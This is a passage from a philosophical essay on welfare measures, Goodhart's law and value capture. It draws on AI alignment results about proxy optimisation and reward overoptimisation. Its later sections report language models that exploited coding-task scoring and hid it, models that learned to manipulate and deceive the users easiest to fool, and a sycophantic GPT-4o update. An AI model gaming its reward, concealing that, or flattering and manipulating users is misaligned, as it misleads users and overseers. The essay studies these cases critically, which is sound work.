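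Adding more questions would help measure some of the goods that people rank highly, but not all of them. People can report in a survey whether they feel secure, because that is a state of mind, but being a good person is not, so their answers can only show whether they believe they are good. A detailed diary might show that the second widower was grieving all along, even though he answered 8. It could also record what he thought about his wife, but not whether he had understood what her death meant.

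Hedonists hold that how well a life goes depends only on how it feels, so for them the only possible fault in a mood score is inaccuracy. Objective list theorists hold that other things also matter in themselves, and these have to be measured separately, for example by testing whether people can read or finding out whether anyone visits them when they are ill. Such measures provide a great deal of information that ratings miss, but the theorists still have to decide how much a visit is worth compared with being able to read.

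## What happens when a welfare measure is maximised

A welfare measure can leave a great deal out and still be a good guide. In an ordinary year, most people whose satisfaction scores rise probably have better lives, so an official who favours programmes that raise the scores will usually do good. Maximising the score is riskier, because the easiest way to keep raising it may be to sacrifice things it leaves out.

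Suppose a woman has twelve units of time and attention to divide among mood, achievement and attachment to other people, and the value of her life is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts:

V = √mood + √achievement + √attachment

The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. She starts with 2 units of mood and 5 of each of the other goods. An optimiser that can measure only mood then moves units into mood, taking equally from achievement and attachment.

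| Mood | Achievement | Attachment | Value of her life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.16 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

The first two units improve her life because she had too little pleasure in it, so anyone who tested the measure at this stage would conclude that it worked. After that, her life gets worse while her mood score keeps rising. Once mood passes about 6.3, she is worse off than when she started. Most of the loss comes at the end. Her welfare falls by 0.84 as mood rises from 4 to 10, and by another 1.70 as it rises from 10 to 12. No other division of the twelve units leaves her worse off than putting them all into mood.

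These results depend on the square roots, which make the value of her life fall sharply when she gives up the last of anything. If the value of her life were simply the number of units, every division would have a value of 12 and the optimiser would do no harm. If only mood mattered, as a hedonist might say, twelve units of mood would be the best life available to her. The example shows how a measure that works well can stop working, but not that any real measure of welfare behaves like this.

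### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and each can affect wellbeing scores.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the best score is usually partly due to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, suppose a charity tests a hundred small programmes and picks the one with the largest measured gain in life satisfaction, 0.6 points. If the average programme does nothing and half the variation in measured gains is chance, the chosen programme's true gain is probably nearer 0.3. The charity should expect a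 smaller gain than it measured, but it has still made the best choice it could. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to deal with.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it was correlated with the goal. Among people in ordinary moods, the more cheerful ones may well cope better with life. Someone in a manic episode can be more cheerful than any of them while she spends her savings and drives away her friends. Data about ordinary moods would not reveal this. The woman with twelve units has the same problem, because her mood and the value of her life rise together only until her mood reaches 4.

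A measure can also be correlated with the goal without causing it, which is called causal Goodhart. Contented shop assistants smile more, but ordering them to smile will not make them contented. In adversarial Goodhart, people game the measure. If a government paid schools according to their pupils' wellbeing scores, a head teacher might hold the survey just before the holidays, when pupils are likely to be in a good mood. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial cases further, according to how the regulator and the people being regulated behave.

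### Goal, measure and discrepancy

To find out when a small error becomes dangerous, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

The goal, G, is how good an option really is. M is the option's measured score, and the discrepancy ξ is M minus G, so an option with a positive ξ looks better than it is. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M, and stronger optimisation keeps fewer of them. The model describes what happens to G among the options that remain.

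The answer depends largely on how common very large discrepancies are. Human heights have light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Fortunes have heavy tails, because a few people are thousands of times richer than the average. If goal and discrepancy both follow normal distributions, which have light tails, and are independent of each other, a very high score is usually partly real and partly error. For a high threshold m, the average goal among options that score above it is roughly

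E[G | M > m] ≈ m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a quarter of the goal's variance, about four-fifths of a high score reflects the goal, however high the threshold.

Suppose a government compares 1,000 programmes. It measures 997 of them perfectly, and their true gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point of life satisfaction. The other three have no true benefit but persuade people to give answers 3 points higher. Across all the programmes, the correlation between measured and true gains is about 0.86, which most social scientists would consider high. If the government adopts the 100 programmes with the highest measured gains, it gets 97 good ones and the three useless ones, with an average true gain of about 0.92. Adopting only the top three would produce no true gain, because those are the three that only change people's answers.

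El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the discrepancies between goal and measure have heavy tails. If the correlation between the two is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This minimum is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious. Under it, the government would have kept about 60% of its programmes, although adopting a tenth of them worked out well.

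Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define several possible outcomes. The normal distributions above usually produce the benign one: as the threshold rises, M says less and less about which of the remaining options is better, but G keeps rising anyway. In a weak case, G stays short of its maximum however hard we optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which it levels off, so that further optimisation is useless but harmless. In a strong case, G falls to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for cases where goal and measure are negatively correlated among the top options.)

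Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong case combines heavy tails with a discrepancy that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The average goal then falls in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means lighter tails. If b is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. Surprisingly, lighter tails make the goal fall faster in this example, so the discrepancy's relation to the goal can matter as much as how heavy its tails are. Self-reports of wellbeing could follow a similar pattern. If Sen was right about the widows of Bengal, their deprivation made their answers misleading. Someone seeking the society with the fewest complaints might then choose one where people had given up complaining.

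The model does not fit wellbeing surveys exactly. No answer can be higher than 10, so the discrepancy for any one person is limited, and theorems about what happens as m tends to infinity do not literally apply. Near the top of the scale, the important quantity is the share of 10s that come from excellent lives. The basic model also treats the options as fixed. In a simple simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang let an algorithm's recommendations change its user's preferences, and found that a strong case of Goodhart's law could arise. They conclude that testing an algorithm on old data is not enough. A wellbeing policy that changes what people expect of life raises the same difficulty, and people may come to value the score for its own sake.

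Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will start to do harm. They are probably right that this point can't be predicted, at least for wellbeing scores, because finding it would require measuring G directly. Their claim about the default is less secure, because which case occurs depends on the discrepancy's tails and its relation to the goal, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to study how common heavy tails are in real applications.

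### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

A wellbeing score can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but tells a machine to maximise a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

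They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the score. That would raise the score, so the machine would not yet have settled. The woman's achievement and attachment were reduced in this way.

Their main theorem shows that, under two conditions, optimisation eventually takes the person's utility below any given level. One condition, compactness, is that for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or very bad. This can happen when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. The other condition is that some attribute left out of the score can fall low enough. If both hold, the result doesn't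 depend on which attributes the person puts in the score, as long as she leaves at least one out, or on how the machine maximises it.

The woman with twelve units can lose only a limited amount because her achievement and attachment cannot go below zero. Her life could become arbitrarily bad only if attachment could turn into something worse than its absence, such as hatred, with no limit on how bad it could get.

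Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. They value the sum of the four, but the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 16. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers maximise only revenue and quality, diversity and wellbeing fall to zero, their minimum, and the site ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and quality, for a total of 14.1. The designers leave out wellbeing because it is the hardest to measure.

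Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted attributes fall to their lowest values but thinks the main theorem does not explain when this is harmful. He imagines a world with happiness and beauty, where the maximum of either alone is about 4.25 units and the best combination is about 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a gain if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, even though a measure can obviously fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

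He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state contains more than the minimum of some feature that the measure omits. Maximising the measure then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with only the minimum of that feature would be worse than the present one. Maximising the measure then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

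Actual Balance is a useful test because we have to decide how much an omitted good is worth in order to apply it. For example, we have to decide whether every possible world in which nobody was attached to anyone would be worse than the actual one, however cheerful its inhabitants were. Many people would say yes, but others might hesitate when they remembered how many people are now hungry or in agony.

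### Measures that mention everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that putting every good into the index may not fix the problem, because the index can still trade one good for another at the wrong rate. Suppose a statistician gives the woman 1.1 points for each unit of mood and 1 point for each unit of achievement or attachment. She gets the highest possible score, 13.2, by putting all twelve units into mood. The index includes all three goods and overvalues mood by only 10%, but maximising it leads to the worst division.

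Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the possible states are bounded. They consider the frontier of states from which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Even the state on that frontier that is worst by people's real values maximises some index that rises with every attribute. In their example, a machine runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

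They also show that a machine's values can be highest exactly where ours are lowest, even if the two differ noticeably in only an arbitrarily small proportion of possible situations. We can construct such values by starting with human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. In a simpler version of the problem, a machine controls two railway switches and agrees with its designers about three of the four possible settings, but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

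These theorems show that disastrous measures exist, but they don't show that anyone is likely to adopt one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the measure with the spike as not particularly natural. No statistician would design an index that ranked universal misery first. Setting the wrong rates of exchange is a much easier mistake to make, because somebody has to choose the weights and there is no agreed way to do it.

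But not every mistake about weights is disastrous. Suppose the statistician takes square roots before applying the same weights, so that the index is 1.1√mood + √achievement + √attachment. The highest score comes from about 4.5 units of mood and 3.7 of each of the others, which gives the woman a welfare of 5.99, almost the maximum. The error in the weight is still 10%, but each additional unit adds less to this index than the one before, as it does to her welfare. Partly for this reason, the Human Development Index has used a geometric mean since 2010, which prevents a country from fully compensating for terrible schooling with high income.

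Rewarding a means to an end can be as harmful as getting the weights wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that receives a large reward for reaching its final goal and, by mistake, a small one for remaining at a step on the way, so it may stay at that step forever. Similarly, a bereavement clinic might earn 1 point for each week a patient spends in therapy and 20 points when she recovers, then wait 50 weeks for another patient. The clinic would average about 0.4 points a week if it cured patients almost at once, but 1 point a week if it kept a patient in therapy and never cured her.

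### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and fragile values

In his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving future AI systems the aim of making people happy. They would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, replied that such a machine might use the number of smiling faces as its criterion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) recounts his argument that the most efficient way to maximise that number would be to fill the universe with molecular smileys.

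Hibbard thought this was unfair. He argued that a superintelligent machine would be better than any human at telling a happy person from a tiny picture of one, and he and others doubted that anything that confused the two could count as intelligent. This answers the worry about confusion, but a machine that can tell the two apart could still make more smileys if it maximises a count of smiles. Even a machine that measured real happiness without error would have a strong reason to drug everyone or connect them to Nozick's machines, because they really would be happy. Improving the measure therefore doesn't settle whether happiness is the right target.

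In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued more generally that a future shaped by almost all human values might still be worthless if one important value were missing. One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it spends eternity repeating a single perfect experience. Another mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either.

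These examples are persuasive about boredom and contact with reality, but they don't show that every value is equally important. A future without the smell of rain would be slightly worse than one with it, but nobody would call it worthless. How fragile value is also depends on what counts as a small change. The statistician's two indices contain the same 10% error, yet one ruins the woman's life and the other does almost no harm. People's values also differ, so if every small difference led to disaster, a future that perfectly suited one decent person would be a disaster by her neighbour's values. Some philosophers may accept that conclusion, but it is a reason to doubt that value is so fragile.

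Heylighen objects that the argument about smileys does not fit present AI systems, because nobody gives a language model a formula for happiness. Such models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and he thinks they absorb human values along with knowledge. This is a good point about where their values come from, but companies also train them to get high scores from people, so the problem of optimising a measure returns at a later stage.

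### Evidence from training on approval

No government has maximised a wellbeing score hard enough to show what would happen. The nearest evidence comes from AI developers, who often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer and then train a language model to score highly on it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Since asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, they let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained other models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against an imitation, its score went on rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the best, the large model's score roughly followed the curve

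R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original behaviour. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Bigger imitations, trained on more data, could withstand more optimisation.

That work is now dated. By its own account, its models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and its curves might not hold for more capable models. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models exploited the scoring of coding tasks and hid that they had done so.

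Later results also show that harm is not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on inaccurate rewards in many small simulated environments. The true reward eventually fell in about a fifth of their experiments.

Averages can hide harm caused by maximising a welfare measure. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues reported that some language models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else. A high average approval score would not have revealed the problem. Real users may be harder to fool than simulated ones.

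OpenAI discovered a similar weakness in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding the flattery in check. The usual automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

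A thumbs-up is a little like a life satisfaction score, because people rate something in their own lives by their own standards. The case shows that such ratings can be misleading even when they are sincere. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, and it did not measure whether users were worse off. The company also noticed its mistake within days because people complained, whereas a treatment that left people unable to miss anyone might produce no complaints.

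### Whether this applies to grief, longing and striving

The theorems about omitted goods apply to grief, longing and striving only if they are part of what we want, the measure leaves them out, and having more of them means a lower score. Otherwise, maximising the measure might not remove them, or we might have no reason to mind if it did.

Grief clearly lowers the score on a mood measure, because sorrow counts against the person who feels it, so even weak optimisation would favour reducing sorrow. It is less certain that sorrow is part of the goal. Some possible worlds without sorrow also have no torture, famine or early death, and few people who value grief would say that all of those worlds are worse than ours. Sorrow therefore fails Neth's test of Actual Balance. It more plausibly passes Minimal Balance, because if people still die in the best possible world, perhaps someone there should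 be sad about it. The other things that make grief valuable, such as loyalty and understanding what has happened, need not lower anyone's score.

The effect on longing depends on how far someone tries to raise the score. An official who wants somewhat higher scores could just help people manage their longings, as the findings on *Sehnsucht* suggest. Someone determined to get everyone to 10 would have to go further, because a longing that lowered a person's score by even a tenth of a point would keep them below 10.

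Striving is the strongest candidate for inclusion in the goal, since many people who see no value in sorrow do value achievement. It is also the least clearly opposed to a high score, because people may be proud of unpleasant effort afterwards, and a satisfaction score can include that pride. But an optimiser could find a quicker way to produce the pride, such as a pill that made the violinist feel as if she had mastered the concerto. The pill would raise her score as much as years of practice would.

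### When maximising the measure does no harm

A hedonist can accept all these theorems and still see no reason to preserve achievement or attachment for their own sake, because the hedonist's only goal is pleasant feeling. But scores can change when feelings don't, so a hedonist would be misled as easily as anyone else by the three useless programmes that changed only people's answers.

Some people are also so badly off that even crude optimisation would help them. Suppose illness and poverty leave a man with only 1 unit each of mood, achievement and attachment, so that his life is worth 3. If someone raised his total to 12 units but put them all into mood, his life would be worth 3.46, which is better than before but less than the 6 that the same 12 units could have given him. Most officials could not produce such an extreme result, because a minister who chooses the best of twenty ordinary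 programmes cannot turn all of everyone's attachment into mood.

Maximising mood might also be safe if a good mood depends on having other goods. The woman with twelve units could always improve her mood by giving up other things, but real people may not be able to. Suppose nobody can have more units of mood than of attachment, because people without friends are miserable. An optimiser that maximises her mood would then give her 6 units of mood, 6 of attachment and none of achievement, which makes her life worth 4.90. If her mood also cannot exceed her achievement, because idle people are miserable too, the optimiser has to give her 4 units of each. This is the best life available, even though the optimiser maximises only mood. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that reducing an omitted good always allows more of a measured one.

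People today are probably close to this last case. Most seem to need other people and something worth doing to stay in a good mood, which helps to explain why policies that raise wellbeing scores look so harmless. But this dependence reflects the means available today. If someone invented a drug that kept people in excellent spirits without friends or work, the optimiser would no longer have to give the woman either. It would raise her mood from 4 units to 12, and the value of her life would fall from 6.00 to 3.46.

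## How people come to value the score

After a bad winter, Ruth starts rating her mood from 0 to 10 in an app every evening. Within weeks she can see that long walks help and late nights don't, and she changes her habits. A year later she is trying to keep up her monthly average. When an old friend dies, she weeps through the funeral, enters a 3 that evening and is annoyed to see her average slip below 7. She thinks she might skip the next funeral and send flowers instead, to protect her average.

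Ruth's values have moved towards the measure, so she sees no gap between it and what she wants. Goodhart's law doesn't quite describe this change. When a measure drifts away from its target, people who still want the target can notice and complain, as users did when ChatGPT began to flatter them.

Suppose Ruth is the woman with twelve units of time and attention, whose life was best, at 6.00, with 4 units each of mood, achievement and attachment. Now she gives achievement and attachment only half the weight of mood:

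√mood + ½√achievement + ½√attachment

Her best division is now 8 units of mood and 2 of each of the others. Moving to it raises the value of her life from 4.00 to 4.24 by her new values, but lowers it from 6.00 to 5.66 by her old ones. If she were asked in a survey whether she was getting what she wanted, her answer would reflect only the gain.

### Nguyen's definition

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) names this process and gives three conditions for it. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, her surroundings, often an institution, present her with an explicit version of one of them, usually simplified or numerical. Third, that version comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life, without her adapting it to her own circumstances.

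His main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how American students choose law schools. Before *US News and World Report* published its rankings, applicants often had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that they wanted the "best" school, meaning the one ranked highest. Some were only being practical, since employers read the rankings too, and responding to an incentive is not value capture. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found a purer case among governments. The committee behind the Human Development Index warned loudly that its ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments became very keen to raise their rank, although no reward depended on it.

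In her first weeks with the app, Ruth wanted to feel better and checked whether the ratings were helping. Using a number as a guide in this way is not value capture either. She would probably still say, sincerely, that friendship matters more to her than her average, but she now looks at the number to decide whether a day went well. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the measure has replaced the way she applies her values without changing how she describes them.

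### Why numbers win

Numbers have an advantage in private reasoning because they are clear. Nguyen describes two friends of a relative who, on a long European holiday with her, refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art. They had a count of their steps and nothing comparable for art or friendship. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe what they can process easily, and numbers are easy to process. A clear target is also a relief to someone like Ruth, who may not know whether she was a good friend to the woman who died but knows that 7.2 is better than 6.9.

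Numbers also help people justify themselves to others. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who contrasts two English measures of land. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it easy to administer but less informative about what the land is worth. Ruth's ratings are like acres in that her doctor will understand at once if she says she averaged 6.9 in March, whereas explaining what her friend meant to her might take all afternoon.

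### The cost of ready-made values

Nguyen thinks value capture saves effort and isn't always wrong, but that it has a drawback people tend to overlook. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn what to care about by trying out aims and seeing how life goes under them. When Nguyen began rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant routes that he could climb delicately, and came home from climbing trips restored and happy. Someone who keeps the official aim whatever happens can't learn from experience in this way.

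This argument applies better to step counts than to Ruth's mood scores. Millgram takes feelings such as interest as signs that an aim suits someone, and feelings such as boredom as signs that it doesn't. A mood score seems to record exactly these signs, so a defender of the app could say that Ruth is learning from experience more carefully than most people. But she can't tell from a single number what the experience was about. If she records a 3 after a day in a job she hates and another after a funeral, the first is a reason to look for a new job, but the second doesn't give her a reason to avoid funerals.

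In *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a Tanner Humanities Center interview about his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen says that he first blamed institutional metrics for leaving out context, then realised that games do the same. A board game may award one point per cow, which is as crude as a school league table, yet people love it. His new explanation is that players can stop, switch to another game or rewrite the rules, whereas a student cannot opt out of her grade average. The book therefore gives more weight to who controls a score and less to how simple it is.

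Ruth does not fit this explanation well because nobody makes her use the app. She could delete it at any time, just as she could put away a board game. But she lacks something else Nguyen stresses in the interview, a standpoint from which to ask whether the score is doing her any good. Knowing about the danger does not fully protect people from it. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen still catches himself wanting to cut his child's screen time, although that measure counts an hour of silly videos the same as an hour of building logic gates in Minecraft.

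In *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, Henderson doubts that games are as separate from life as the book suggests. He once played a card that read "Dead Parents" in a game with a friend whose mother had just died. The move was within the rules and spirit of the game, but it still hurt his friend.

### Etkin's experiments

Measuring an activity can make it less enjoyable even if nobody's values change. Etkin's *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* reports six experiments in which some people saw a count of how much they had coloured, walked or read, and others did not. Everyone rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

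| Activity | People | Output with and without a visible count | Enjoyment with and without a visible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring shapes for 10 minutes | 105 | 8.7 and 6.9 shapes | 4.63 and 5.13 |
| Walking for a day, pedometer optional | 91 | about 2,900 and 1,100 steps | 4.82 and 5.33 |
| Walking for a day | 100 | about 3,200 and 1,450 steps | 4.47 and 5.21 |
| Reading for 8 minutes | 310 | 16.1 and 13.4 pages | 5.19 and 5.97 |
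| Reading for 8 minutes, online | 236 | 12.6 and 10.6 pages | 5.27 and 5.64 |
| Reading for 8 minutes, count optional | 66 | 16.7 and 14.4 pages | 4.68 and 5.37 |

(The step counts are converted from averages of logarithms. In the fourth row, the enjoyment scores come from people who read no introduction describing reading as fun or useful. In the fifth, the page counts come from people who did not have to memorise a number while they read.)

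Output rose and enjoyment fell in every experiment, although the fall in enjoyment narrowly missed statistical significance in the first and fifth. In the third, people who looked at their pedometers also felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day (4.59 against 5.18 out of 7). They walked more than twice as far, which is a suspiciously large effect for glancing at a pedometer.

Etkin argues that counting reduces enjoyment by making a pleasure feel like work. In support of this, people who first read that reading is useful and educational enjoyed it no less when they could see a page count. Distraction doesn't seem to be the cause, because in a follow-up to the colouring experiment, people who saw a number after each shape enjoyed themselves less than people who saw a random letter. Most people don't expect the effect, and a separate group Etkin asked predicted that a step count would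 make walking more enjoyable.

The effect persisted after the page count was removed. In the fifth experiment, everyone read for two more minutes without a count, and those who had seen one earlier read an average of 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for the others. In the last experiment, 27% of those who could check their page count wanted to go on reading, compared with 48% of the others. Etkin reports this difference as significant (p = 0.041), but the percentages correspond to 9 and 16 people out of 33 in each group, and a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08.

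These experiments lasted minutes or a day, so they can't show that anyone's values changed. Readers who lost interest when the page count disappeared may have begun to read for the count, or may just have been enjoying the book less. The experiments do show that measured output can rise while the people producing it enjoy themselves less. One might hope to avoid this problem by measuring the enjoyment itself, as Ruth does.

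### The paradox of hedonism

In his *Autobiography* (1873), John Stuart Mill recalled asking himself, at the age of twenty, whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. He recovered still convinced that happiness was the purpose of life, but thinking that people find it only by focusing on something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake. He wrote that people stop being happy when they ask themselves whether they are.

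Henry Sidgwick named this the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that the desire for pleasure defeats its own aim when it is too dominant, because many pleasures depend on wanting something else. One of his examples is a game, which players enjoy fully only if they want to win, as in Nguyen's striving play. As Sidgwick recognised, this does not refute hedonism as a theory of welfare, because a sensible hedonist would put pleasure out of mind for much of the time. But it does give reason to doubt that having people monitor their happiness will make them happier.

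Psychologists have found some evidence for Mill's advice. In 2003 Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein reported that people who tried to feel happy while listening to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, or who kept track of how happy they felt, enjoyed it less than people who simply listened.

Iris Mauss and her colleagues tested the effect of valuing happiness in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (2011). In a survey of 59 women, those who valued happiness more were less happy and had more symptoms of depression, but only if their lives were relatively low in stress. In an experiment with about seventy women, some read an article that praised happiness and others read one that did not. Each then watched a happy or a sad film. After the happy film, those who had read the praise of happiness felt less happy than the others, apparently because they were disappointed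 with how they felt. After the sad film, the article made no difference.

The survey's questionnaire mixed two attitudes. Some items asked how important happiness was to people, and others were closer to worry, such as being concerned about one's happiness even when one feels happy. Felicia Zerwas, Brett Ford, Oliver John and Mauss separated the two in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), using surveys and diaries from 1,815 people. Wanting very much to be happy was mostly harmless. People who worried about their happiness had lower wellbeing, and the diaries suggested that this was because they judged their own feelings during pleasant events and were unhappy about what they found. This evidence is correlational, and unhappy people have more cause to worry about their happiness. Still, it suggests that Mill's advice is too sweeping, because someone can make happiness a goal without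 constantly asking whether she has reached it.

The result for the sad film suggests that even people who value happiness highly don't mind feeling sad when there is something to be sad about. But Ruth rates her happiness every evening, and a 3 lowers her average by the same amount whether she spent the day at a funeral or at a party she didn't enjoy. She now judges the funeral by its effect on the average.

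### Whether she has lost anything

Everyone's values come partly from parents, friends, teachers and religions, so Ruth's new values aren't objectionable just because she didn't invent them. Nguyen agrees. An earlier version of his paper argued that value capture violates autonomy, but he dropped that argument after reading feminist philosophers who stress how social even our most independent choices are. He now says that borrowed values do no harm if people go on to adapt them. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still loved it exactly as she did.

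Adapting a value can't be all that matters, though. Jewish tradition sets aside seven days of mourning for a close relative. A mourner who follows this rule exactly has adopted a numerical standard from outside without changing it, yet the rule may help her grieve, partly because she doesn't have to decide how long is enough. Ruth's standard is no more rigid. It harms Ruth more because it draws her attention away from her friend, while the seven days leave the mourner free to think about the person who died.

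People can also learn things from a measure that they would rather not know. Ruth's ratings might show that she is miserable every Sunday with a man she believes she loves. Nguyen himself cites New York's police, whose early statistics on arrests and closed cases exposed corruption before officers learned to manipulate them. This is a good reason to keep records, but it does not justify value capture. Ruth can discover that she has been deceiving herself only if she treats the ratings as evidence about something else, such as whether the relationship is good for her.

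The hardest case for Nguyen is a captured person who is satisfied. He accepts that she may be wholehearted and full of energy, like a businessman who cares only about money. But his main argument is that people who adapt their values live happier and more interesting lives, and if her life is already happy and interesting, the argument gives her no reason to change. He could reply that she would have been happier still with better-fitting values. That may be true of many people, but nothing guarantees it is true of her.

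Whether she has lost anything then depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare is life satisfaction, she has gained. A hedonist will agree if she feels better, but will also ask whether missing funerals will leave her lonelier in ten years. A desire theorist has to choose whether to judge by her old desires or her new ones. Her new desires resemble adaptive preferences, except that they have shrunk to fit what she can count rather than what she can get. An objective-list theorist can simply say that she has lost some of her attachment to other people, however little she misses it.

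Someone who cares about her daily wellbeing rating rather than how she feels is less able to notice when the rating is wrong. Suppose she gradually learns to enter an 8 on days that would once have been a 6. She might catch the error if she still cared about how she felt, but now she has no reason to look for it. This does her no harm if her ratings happen to stay accurate, but the risk that they won't should worry a hedonist as much as anyone.

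We can't conclude that Ruth has lost something just because she would have been dismayed a year ago by what she has become. A teenager who despises opera would be dismayed to learn that she will love it at forty, and nobody thinks she will have lost anything. But the older woman can point to things in the music that she could not hear before. Ruth has learned nothing new about her friend, or about death, that would make the funeral matter less. If her sorrow was fitting, she used to see something about her friend's death that she is now beginning to overlook. A hedonist can reply that the sorrow was only painful, and no record of Ruth's moods could settle whether that is right.

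## Ways of using welfare measures without maximising them

Ruth could keep her app and stop trying to raise her average. She might open it only to look for long runs of very low scores, and go to her friends' funerals even if doing so lowered that month's figure. Governments and designers of AI systems can also use a welfare measure without maximising it. They can broaden it, limit what they will sacrifice to raise it, stop optimising early, use it only to find people in serious trouble, or let each person decide whether she wants help.

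### Income or guesswork

The strongest argument for using wellbeing scores in policy is that officials who ignore them have to rely on something else, usually money or their own hunches. Suppose a bereavement service raises the life satisfaction of 500 widowed people by 0.4 points for a year. It probably adds nothing to their incomes, so an official who looks only at money sees a cost. Measured by wellbeing, the service produces 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million at HM Treasury's 2021 value, which gives a finance ministry a reason to fund it.

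Officials can also ask people what they would pay for things that have no price. But people on a rich street will offer more than people on a poor one for the same quiet night's sleep, because they have more to spend. Officials can correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's money, but to choose the weight they need some idea of how much an extra pound improves a poor person's life, which is a question about welfare.

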